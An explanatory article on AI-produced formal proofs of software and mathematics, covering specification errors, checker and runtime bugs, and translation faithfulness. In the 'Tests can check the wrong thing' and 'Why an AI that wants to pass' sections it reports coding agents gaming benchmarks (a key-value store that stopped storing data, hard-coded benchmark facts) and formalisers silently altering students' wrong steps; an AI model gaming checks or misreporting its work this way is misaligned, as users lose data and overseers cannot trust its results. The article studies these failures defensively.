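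An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false. No fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of the possible inputs below 64 MB, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The conversion also avoided much of the work of writing specifications, because the libraries' developers had already decided what to test and which results counted as failures.

Claude proved theorems for 239 entry points in about 180 million lines of Rocq. For cJSON, one of the libraries, which reads the JSON data format, the proof took about 630,000 lines to cover 391 lines of its C code, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C. This is about 70 times the ratio for seL4, even though seL4's theorem covers much more than the absence of crashes. One reason is that the cJSON proof deals with machine instructions, while the original seL4 proof dealt with C code and assumed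 the compiler was correct.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made it write past the end of the memory set aside for them, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. OSS-Fuzz had been testing these libraries continually, so this is good evidence that heavy fuzzing can miss serious bugs.

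The researchers also compared proof with random testing on seven bugs they had planted. Random tests missed five of the bugs, and the proof missed none. With a sound checker, nobody can complete the proof if a bug violates the theorem, so the perfect score mainly shows that the theorem covered all seven bugs. The proof would have missed a bug that didn't violate the theorem, however good the prover.

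These theorems cover only the code that the fuzz tests reach, and a library may contain functions that nobody wrote a fuzz test for. A program can also satisfy the theorems and still give wrong answers, except where an assertion checks the result. The proofs assume that the program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and that the hardware works as described.

The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. Most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library, so their machine code differs from the code in the proofs. A bug that Claude found in the C source will usually affect them too, but the proof that no such bugs remain doesn't automatically apply to their machine code, because another compiler could introduce an error or expose one that has no effect on RISC-V.

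In two cases, the project also covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the format's published definition. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python programs should behave.

Python has no official formal definition, so the researchers also had to check that description. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, and the results matched 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 disagreements came from known edge cases. Testing suited this check because a proof about the interpreter couldn't show that the description matched the Python people use.

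### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind published a proof of a more ambitious kind of property in November 2026. Signal is a messaging app, and WhatsApp uses the same encryption protocol, the rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that Signal's own implementation, a library called libsignal, has several security properties:

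- authentication, which means that an attacker can't pass off a message as coming from someone else
- handshake secrecy, which means that an attacker can't learn the secret that two phones agree on when they first connect
- forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages
- post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again after a theft, once the phones have exchanged new keys

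Some of the proofs are symbolic and others computational. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption can't be broken, so an attacker can intercept, copy and rearrange messages but can't decrypt one without its key. This is good for finding flaws in the order or structure of messages. A computational proof is more realistic, because it treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any practical program. It shows that the attacker has only a tiny chance of success if the underlying mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

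The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. For future attackers with quantum computers, the team proved only handshake secrecy, and only symbolically, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Signal designed its current handshake to resist quantum computers, so the limited proof leaves a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the handshake is weak.

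The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof in a four-week project. (DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million.) The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify what is to be proved and describe the processor's instructions. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the trusted lines in 130 hours, while reading the proofs would take about 16 years of full-time work. The trusted lines still require a lot of careful reading, and a mistake in any of them could weaken the result.

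To test whether the theorems would catch real mistakes, the researchers put two historical bugs back into the code. The agents then proved that each bug violated a symbolic security theorem, which is stronger evidence than a failed proof would have been. But two known bugs are a small sample, and they can't show how many other kinds of mistake the theorems would catch.

The agents found no new flaws in the parts of libsignal that they verified. They worked on the binary of a small command-line program built with the library, and the proofs cover only conversations between two people. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, and key generation among the omissions. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could compute them and read the messages without breaking any other part of the protocol.

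The proofs also leave out side channels, such as differences in how long a calculation takes. WhatsApp's users can't rely on the result, because WhatsApp runs its own software.

Researchers had already proved the security of protocols from machine code. Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a system that does this for ARM and RISC-V processors. DeepMind's narrower claim to be first concerns unmodified code from a widely used implementation.

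### Proofs for ordinary PCs

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, and most Linux systems use a standard C library called glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for this combination by the security company Zellic and its partner V12. They began in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on 30 October.

Even a very simple C program is complicated on this system, because glibc runs a long start-up procedure before the program's own code. This procedure typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as its equivalent on the RISC-V system that Anthropic and Theorem used. It includes a highly optimised routine for comparing pieces of text. A proof has to account for every path through that routine, which has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps to other places in the code, compared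 with 14 instructions and four jumps in the RISC-V version.

Zellic's theorem covers every run of a program, from when Linux starts it to when it exits. If the program reaches its own code, it must end in one of the ways the specification allows. The program may also crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, including what it can print.

The result depends on restrictive assumptions. The processor must match the one in the researchers' test machine, Linux must not refuse the program's requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The program must also be single-threaded and have glibc built into its file, whereas most Linux programs load glibc separately when they start. The proof shows that the method can work on ordinary PCs, but it doesn't yet cover the way software usually runs on them.

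### How often AI succeeds

Large projects show what AI can prove with expert help and a lot of computing, while benchmarks measure how often models succeed on a fixed set of tasks. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The verification tools Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the proof, whereas a model using Lean has to supply more of it itself. The tasks also differed across the three tools, so the scores aren't a pure comparison of them.

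On an easier test, in which the model receives a finished Dafny program and only has to add the missing hints for the solver, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. All these results predate the models used in the 2026 projects, and today's models would probably do much better.

In the more recent CPython project, which used real code, fewer than half of the functions that the reviewing agent checked were acceptable at first, mostly because the theorems were true but too weak to be useful. Repeated criticism helped a great deal. In one file, the number of accepted functions rose from none out of 142 at the first review to 135 at the fifth. Still, accepted functions make up only about 16% of CPython. Benchmarks that supply the specification don't test whether a model can decide what is worth proving.

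### What the different theorems guarantee

A user who hears that a program is "formally verified" needs to know which property somebody proved. The projects above proved three main kinds, and a bad program could satisfy each of them:

| Property | What the theorem guarantees | Example | A bad program that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-freedom | The program exits normally on every input covered | 239 entry points in open-source libraries | A calculator that answers 0 to every question |
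| Functional correctness | The program gives the specified answer on every input covered | The range-counting function in CPython | A faithful implementation of an encryption method that attackers can break |
| Protocol security | An attacker of a specified kind can't read or forge messages | Signal's conversations between two people | A messaging program that never delivers a message |

Crash-freedom is the easiest property to specify, because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't corrupt its own memory. It also helps security, since attackers often use memory errors to take over computers. For a program that calculates tax, though, a wrong bill is usually worse than a crash, because people are more likely to notice the crash.

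Proving functional correctness requires a formal definition of the right answer. For a compression program, the definition can be as simple as requiring that decompression return the original file. A tax program would need the tax rules, including the exceptions, written in formal language. The theorem may cover less of the system than users expect. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the runtime used by a verified compression program (examined in a later section).

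A specification for a secure protocol also has to state what an attacker can do. The Signal theorems cover an attacker who interferes with messages on the network, but not one who measures the phone's timing or looks over the user's shoulder. They also don't show that the app delivers messages reliably, and showing that would take a different theorem or a test.

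## What if the proof is of the wrong statement?

Suppose a company asks an AI model for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and approves this specification:

*For every input list, each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.*

The model returns a program that ignores its input and outputs an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification on every input. The model can prove this in a few lines, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

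This is a specification error. The proof is valid, but the statement is weaker than what people meant, or different from it. The mistake is easy to make when specifying what a sorting program should do. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, recommends property-based testing and gives the example of a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

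To fix this, the specification has to require that each number appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. If it only required every number in the input to appear in the output, the program could drop repeats and turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

| What the program does | Output for 3, 1, 3 | Output in order | In order, no value missing | In order, same count of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
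| Returns an empty list | (empty) | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Drops repeats | 1, 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Sorts correctly | 1, 3, 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last specification allows only one output for each list of numbers, but it doesn't cover speed. A program could meet it by trying every ordering until it found the sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete specification for a real application is often longer and harder to write than the program.

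### Errors that make a proof impossible, and errors that make it easy

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. It is a guide to claims that a computer has checked a theorem, and one of its examples is a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The wrong version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because a = b = c = 0 is a solution.

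Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement anyway. But nobody can prove it, so anyone who tries will probably discover the mistake.

An error that makes a statement too weak instead makes it easier to prove. One way to weaken a statement is to include an assumption that nothing satisfies. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI translator received the deliberately wrong step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51." The right answer is 45, or 9 × 5. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

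Default values can cause a similar problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function will silently set n to 0, and Lean will accept theorems about a number that the original text failed to define.

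### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A Lean expert can spot the error in the Fermat example by reading two lines, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose contents human experts check carefully.

Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced an AI-generated proof of it in Lean. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met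 anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

Buzzard thinks the proof itself is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real group. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. This reasoning doesn't work for a definition that is too loose, because a list that includes too many groups is easier to prove complete.

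### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had produced in an average of about three hours each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without any, because of a sign error.

A paper published with Lean code may still have a main theorem that the code doesn't prove. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, describing the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published them while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

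Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive result, but it isn't the conjecture. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would wrongly assume that the computer had checked a proof of the conjecture.

For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones by mid-November. Buzzard had no reason to expect mismatches.

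### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which this happens. The company published a written proof and a Lean proof.

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a collection of Lean code, contains a formal proof that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The official prize problem lists this as one of the acceptable answers. Because the theorem allows an outside force, it doesn't show that a fluid can break down without one.

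Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean proof doesn't match the written proof. At one point, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. The written proof splits a function into waves and uses terms that shrink with the third power of the frequency, which is enough to make their sum finite. The Lean proof uses a ready-made result in which the terms shrink with the fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

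In the other place, the Lean proof uses a different argument from the written proof and reaches a different bound. It does not use a theorem that the written proof cites from elsewhere.

Neither difference weakens the final theorem, because Lean checked every step that leads to it. Bastounis and colleagues also don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's m + 4 estimate can't rely on the Lean code for it.

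A smaller example in the same article shows how a request to formalise a wrong argument can produce a correct formal proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean verified, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the user's.

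Bastounis and colleagues conclude that written proofs with Lean code need the same peer review as any others. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes their findings and adds that a different proof of the intended statement can still establish that the statement is true. Bastounis and colleagues also accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. In *Proofs and Prompts*, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman is more sceptical. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself.

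How much a mismatch matters depends on why people want the proof. Someone who uses a verified program needs only the theorem about it. Mathematicians also read proofs for ideas to use elsewhere, so it matters to them if the written argument hasn't been checked.

### Can a translator always be faithful?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses texts that define a number N as the smallest n for which some polynomial equation involving n has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution for every n, then N doesn't exist. A faithful translator would have to detect this and reject the text.

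Polynomial equations can encode computer programs, so that the equation for n has a solution exactly when a given program eventually stops on input n. Asking whether N exists is then the same as asking whether the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can answer this for all programs, even with the help of a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem by determining whether any given program stops on a given input. The device could settle any one value of n, but there are infinitely many to check. The construction can be extended to definitions that are harder still, with no upper limit.

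This result rules out a perfect translator that always answers, but not one that sometimes replies "I can't tell". Few authors define a number this way without first showing that it exists. A translator could also write "if N exists, then…", which keeps the missing assumption visible. People face the same limit when they translate by hand. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice, which has to be measured.

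*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean code containing the slip couldn't compile, so the system corrected the slip, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

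A translator of this kind is least reliable on wrong steps, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch. *FaithformBench* (2026) tested eight systems on 12,784 reasoning steps and altered versions of them. All four models specially trained in formalisation often silently corrected wrong steps while translating them, and general-purpose models did so significantly less. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the problem was worst in the specialised models that were best at translating correct statements. They also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time.

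A large-scale example is Meta's translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, announced in spring 2026. Meta checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI models, and reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reactions of Lean users, including a reader who went through those statements and couldn't find one without a fatal error.

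### Tests can check the wrong thing too

Testers can make the same mistake. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a key. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing data. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could calculate each one on request.

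Suppose the benchmark always saved the number 7 times k under key k. A program that returns 7 times k for every key k would pass any number of these tests but lose all of a real customer's data.

Krentsel and colleagues at UC Berkeley identify two gaps here. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. Nobody had written that the database must store whatever values its users supply, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought of it either. The model gap is the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones, in this case between predictable values and arbitrary ones. Testing with random values would have exposed this trick, but the written requirements would still have been incomplete.

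A proof would not have closed either gap. The agent could have assumed the benchmark's pattern and then proved that its program always returned the right value. A proof does close a third gap, where a program violates the written requirements on an input that the tests missed.

The AI-built database engine GenDB-V shows that a proof and a misleading benchmark can coexist. Its developers describe it as formally verified and report that it is 22 to 61 times faster than two established databases, Umbra and DuckDB. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) explains why ordinary query processing cannot achieve a gain of that size. On the author's machine, Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to run all 22 queries in a standard benchmark. Reading the necessary data from memory alone takes about 280 milliseconds, so an engine that processes the queries normally could be roughly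 twice as fast, or a little more with better compression.

The AI agents had prepared special data structures for most of the queries in advance. In a second mode without these structures, they had hard-coded facts about the benchmark's data generator, for instance that customer number k is always in row k − 1. The code checks whether this pattern holds, so the shortcut doesn't necessarily make any answer wrong. But people who read "22 times faster" expect the same speedup on their own data, and correctness proofs don't cover whether they will get it.

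### Why an AI that wants to pass makes gaps worse

A human programmer who receives the faulty sorting specification will almost certainly still write a program that sorts, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. An AI model may have the same knowledge, but if its developers reward it only for passing the check, it gets the same reward for a program that returns an empty list as for one that sorts.

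Suppose a model keeps trying until the checker accepts a program. On each attempt, it has a probability g of finding a good program and a probability b of finding a bad one that fits a gap in the specification. Then:

*Probability that the accepted program is bad = b / (g + b)*

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are good programs that the checker accepts, and 1% are bad programs that it accepts because of gaps in the specification. About 9% of accepted programs are then bad. If a harder task cuts the share of good programs to 0.1% and the share of bad ones stays at 1%, about 91% of accepted programs are bad. Gaps therefore do the most damage on difficult problems, where people are also least able to judge the output themselves. If training rewards the model whenever the checker accepts a program, the share of bad programs accepted may also rise over time as the model learns which shortcuts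 work.

Krentsel and colleagues define reward hacking as selecting a program that scores well because of a gap in the requirements or assumptions. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. The system that corrected students' proofs kept revising until the code compiled, and that alone removed some of the errors it should have preserved.

Locking the approved specification, as Google DeepMind did for AlphaProof Code, stops the model from weakening the theorem to pass. A separate tool can also confirm that the finished proof proves exactly the approved statement. Neither step helps if the specification was already wrong when someone approved it.

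### Reading the specification and trying it on examples

The simplest remedy is for someone other than the AI to read the specification. This would catch the sorting error and the Fermat error, but experts also miss things. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the common elements of two lists. It had two requirements:

- every element of the result appears in both lists
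- no element appears twice in the result

Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong". But an empty list satisfies both conditions, just as in the sorting example. The fix is to require that an element appear in the result *if and only if* it appears in both lists.

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, explains how an automated method found this error. The method starts from test cases with known answers. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. A specification is sound on this case if it allows the right answer. To measure how complete it is, the method changes the answer and counts how many of the wrong versions the specification rules out. If the wrong versions are an empty list, the list 2, and the list 2, 3, 5, GPT-4's specification rules out only the last, for a score of one in three, while the repaired one rules out all three.

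The method works before anyone has written the program. Across the evaluation, it found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. Its results depend on the choice of wrong answers, so an error may go undetected if, for example, nobody thinks of trying an empty list.

People can also prove that a specification rules out a particular bad program. A single input, such as a list containing only 5, is enough to rule out a program that always returns an empty list. Google DeepMind used this approach when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. Requiring an example that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions also helps. It would have exposed the assumption that 3^x = 5 for a natural number x, because no such x exists.

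Only the user can resolve some ambiguities. "Remove duplicates" could turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The system also won't raise a misunderstanding that every candidate program shares, because the programs won't disagree about it.

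Incomplete specifications can still be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

### Comparing independent versions

Several people or AI models can also formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove that their versions are equivalent. If two specifications of a program differ, there is some input and output that one allows and the other rules out. The user can look at that case and decide which version is right.

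Equivalence is less informative for mathematical theorems. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because a proof of A also proves "if B, then A". Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that confuses "there are infinitely many odd numbers" with "there are infinitely many primes". Both are true, so a prover that can prove each of them can also prove them equivalent, although they mean different things.

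*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) instead compares a formal statement's consequences with those of the original. A language model proposes facts that should follow from the intended theorem and facts that should not, and Lean tries to derive each one from the formal version. For example, the misstated Fermat theorem implies that 0³ + 0³ is not 0³, which does not follow from the real theorem. Each attempt is limited to 30 seconds, so Lean can't settle every case.

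On 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, the method caught 89.6% of the wrong translations and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones. AI models acting as judges caught 63.3% of the wrong translations. If 100 of 1,000 translations were wrong, the method would catch about 90 of them and flag 27 correct ones. About ten of the 883 that passed would be wrong. The method also can't detect a difference in convention that has no effect on what Lean can prove.

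Independent versions help less when their authors make the same mistake. The coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment often misread the same ambiguous requirements, and several AI translators may too. An AI judge has the same weakness. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that language models had written for the verification tool Verus.

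### Comparing the specification with the world

Comparing a formal model with the original system on the same inputs, as in the CPython project, is worthwhile even when the model looks right. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method that Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. The case comes from a benchmark in which language models from leading AI companies scored almost 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real systems.

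Hiding some of the checks from the agent also makes shortcuts harder to find. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that a person approve the requirements and that the agent writing the program never see the tests used to evaluate it. The key-value store agent could exploit the predictable values because it knew what the benchmark used. Developers can hide less from an agent writing a proof, because it has to know the theorem. But they can still hide a separate set of tests and run them on the finished program.

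Some requirements become clear only when people see a program at work. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent pays out its first four-figure refund before the company realises that refunds need human approval. They recommend monitoring programs in use, limiting the damage they can do, and revising the requirements after each surprise. If AI writes the proofs, redoing them for a revised specification takes fairly little work. But the company has to be able to withstand the first failure, and some harms may be too hard to specify even afterwards, as a later section discusses.

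## What if the proof checker or the surrounding system is faulty?

Even if the specification is right and the proof checker accepts the proof, other parts of the trusted base can be faulty: the checker's kernel, the compiler, the runtime, the operating system, the processor, or unverified code that runs alongside the verified program.

The kernel is a program too, so it depends on the other layers. A fault in one of them can make the kernel accept a false theorem, or make a program misbehave even though the theorem about it is true.

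### The bugs around lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote the compression program lean-zip and verified it in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack the program, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

Gopinathan first deleted the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code, because an agent that knew the program was verified might have given up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against similar software, and used several tools that detect misuse of memory. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

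One was in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs use for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. It does this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the result is:

*24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23*

The runtime reserves 23 bytes for the array, then lets the program read up to n bytes into it. The excess overwrites whatever is stored next to the array. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated content size of 2^64 − 1 bytes is enough to trigger the bug, which was in every version of Lean at the time.

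The proofs didn't cover this bug because they treat an array as a mathematical object that can always grow. The C++ function that allocates memory for arrays is part of the trusted base, so every Lean proof about a running program assumes that this function works.

The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser used the size stated in the header without comparing it with the actual size of the file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program request more memory than the computer has and crash. The standard unzip program makes the comparison first. Nobody had proved anything about the parser. The missing comparison also let the malicious size reach the runtime, so a proof that the parser rejects impossible sizes would have blocked both attacks.

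The verified code's clean record is weaker evidence for the value of proof than it seems. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, verified or not, and the testing tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors. They would not detect a file that decompressed to the wrong contents, which is the kind of error the theorem rules out.

### Compilers

In the best-known study of bugs around verified software, published in 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance. In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid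 program.

One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof in Rocq that the compiled program behaves like the source program. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing it and found no wrong code from its verified optimisation stages, although the other compilers had many bugs in theirs. They did find bugs in its front end, which turned the text of a C program into the form where the proof began. They also found an error in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, but the description omitted this limit, so the compiler could produce instructions that don't exist. The next program in the chain rejected them.

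Lean's compiler is not verified. Compiler errors can affect even pure mathematics, because Lean lets users settle a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom, a statement taken as true without proof. Trail of Bits found a function for cutting up text whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. On one extreme input, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Together, the two answers imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The Lean team fixed the memory error behind the bug about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

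AI may make it practical to verify more compilers and runtimes. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler that turns Rocq programs into C. The researchers guided it and reviewed the proofs but wrote none of them directly. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes similar work on a garbage collector, the part of a runtime that reclaims unused memory. The researchers had changed the collector to let programs modify stored data, which broke an assumption in the old proof. OpenAI's Codex helped them repair the proof.

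### The code next to the verified code

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together by exchanging messages, and the rules for doing this are easy to get wrong. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced wrong results.

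Of the 16 bugs, eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves after more than eight months of searching. Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings. For instance, Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice. Real networks occasionally do, and the system could then give inconsistent answers.

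This matches the experience with CompCert and lean-zip. In all three studies, the verified part worked well, and the bugs were at its boundaries with the rest of the system. But the studies are small, and the researchers could report only the bugs they found.

### Operating systems and hardware

An operating system normally stops one program from changing another's memory. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an AI system that found and confirmed 948 Linux flaws that would let a user with limited rights gain more control. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. An attacker who gains full control can alter a verified program while it runs, or make a proof checker report success when the proof has failed. A small verified kernel such as seL4 removes much of this risk, but it does far less than Linux.

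Processors can also have faults. Some Pentium chips lacked entries in a table they used for division, so even a program proved correct could give wrong answers on them when dividing certain pairs of numbers. Random hardware errors, such as a single bit changing in memory, are easier to deal with, because the same error is very unlikely to recur when the check runs again on another computer. A design fault affects every copy of the chip, so the second computer should have a different kind of processor.

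People have also tried to verify all the layers together. The slides *machines 2015* (2015) describe the "CLI verified stack" from the 1980s, which included a microprocessor, an assembler, compilers, an operating system and applications. Its developers proved that the processor's logic gates correctly carried out its machine code. The proofs for the assembler and related programs needed 3,326 lemmas, or intermediate theorems. A stack like this has far fewer unverified layers, but the proof for the lowest layer relies on a mathematical model of logic gates, so it can't rule out manufacturing faults in the physical chip.

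### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A soundness bug in the kernel is especially serious because one false theorem is enough to prove anything. For example, if a kernel accepts 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by the difference between any two numbers shows that the difference is 0, so all numbers are equal.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and nobody has found a starting number that never reaches 1.

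Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separately written proof checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean users can define new types of data, including types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Before checking such a definition, the kernel replaces it with a simpler one. This step sometimes dropped part of the original, which the kernel then never checked. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the faulty definition, but a program inside a Lean file could send it directly to the kernel.

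Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a different bug and failed to check a name inside another kind of expression. The disproof placed an expression that exploited this second bug in the part Lean's kernel skipped, so neither checker detected the error.

Gopinathan traced the problem and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team wrote a fix within an hour and released it the same day, three days after Kumar published the disproof. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and its developer had fixed it about a week earlier, so the trick worked only against an outdated version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

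### More ways to prove a falsehood

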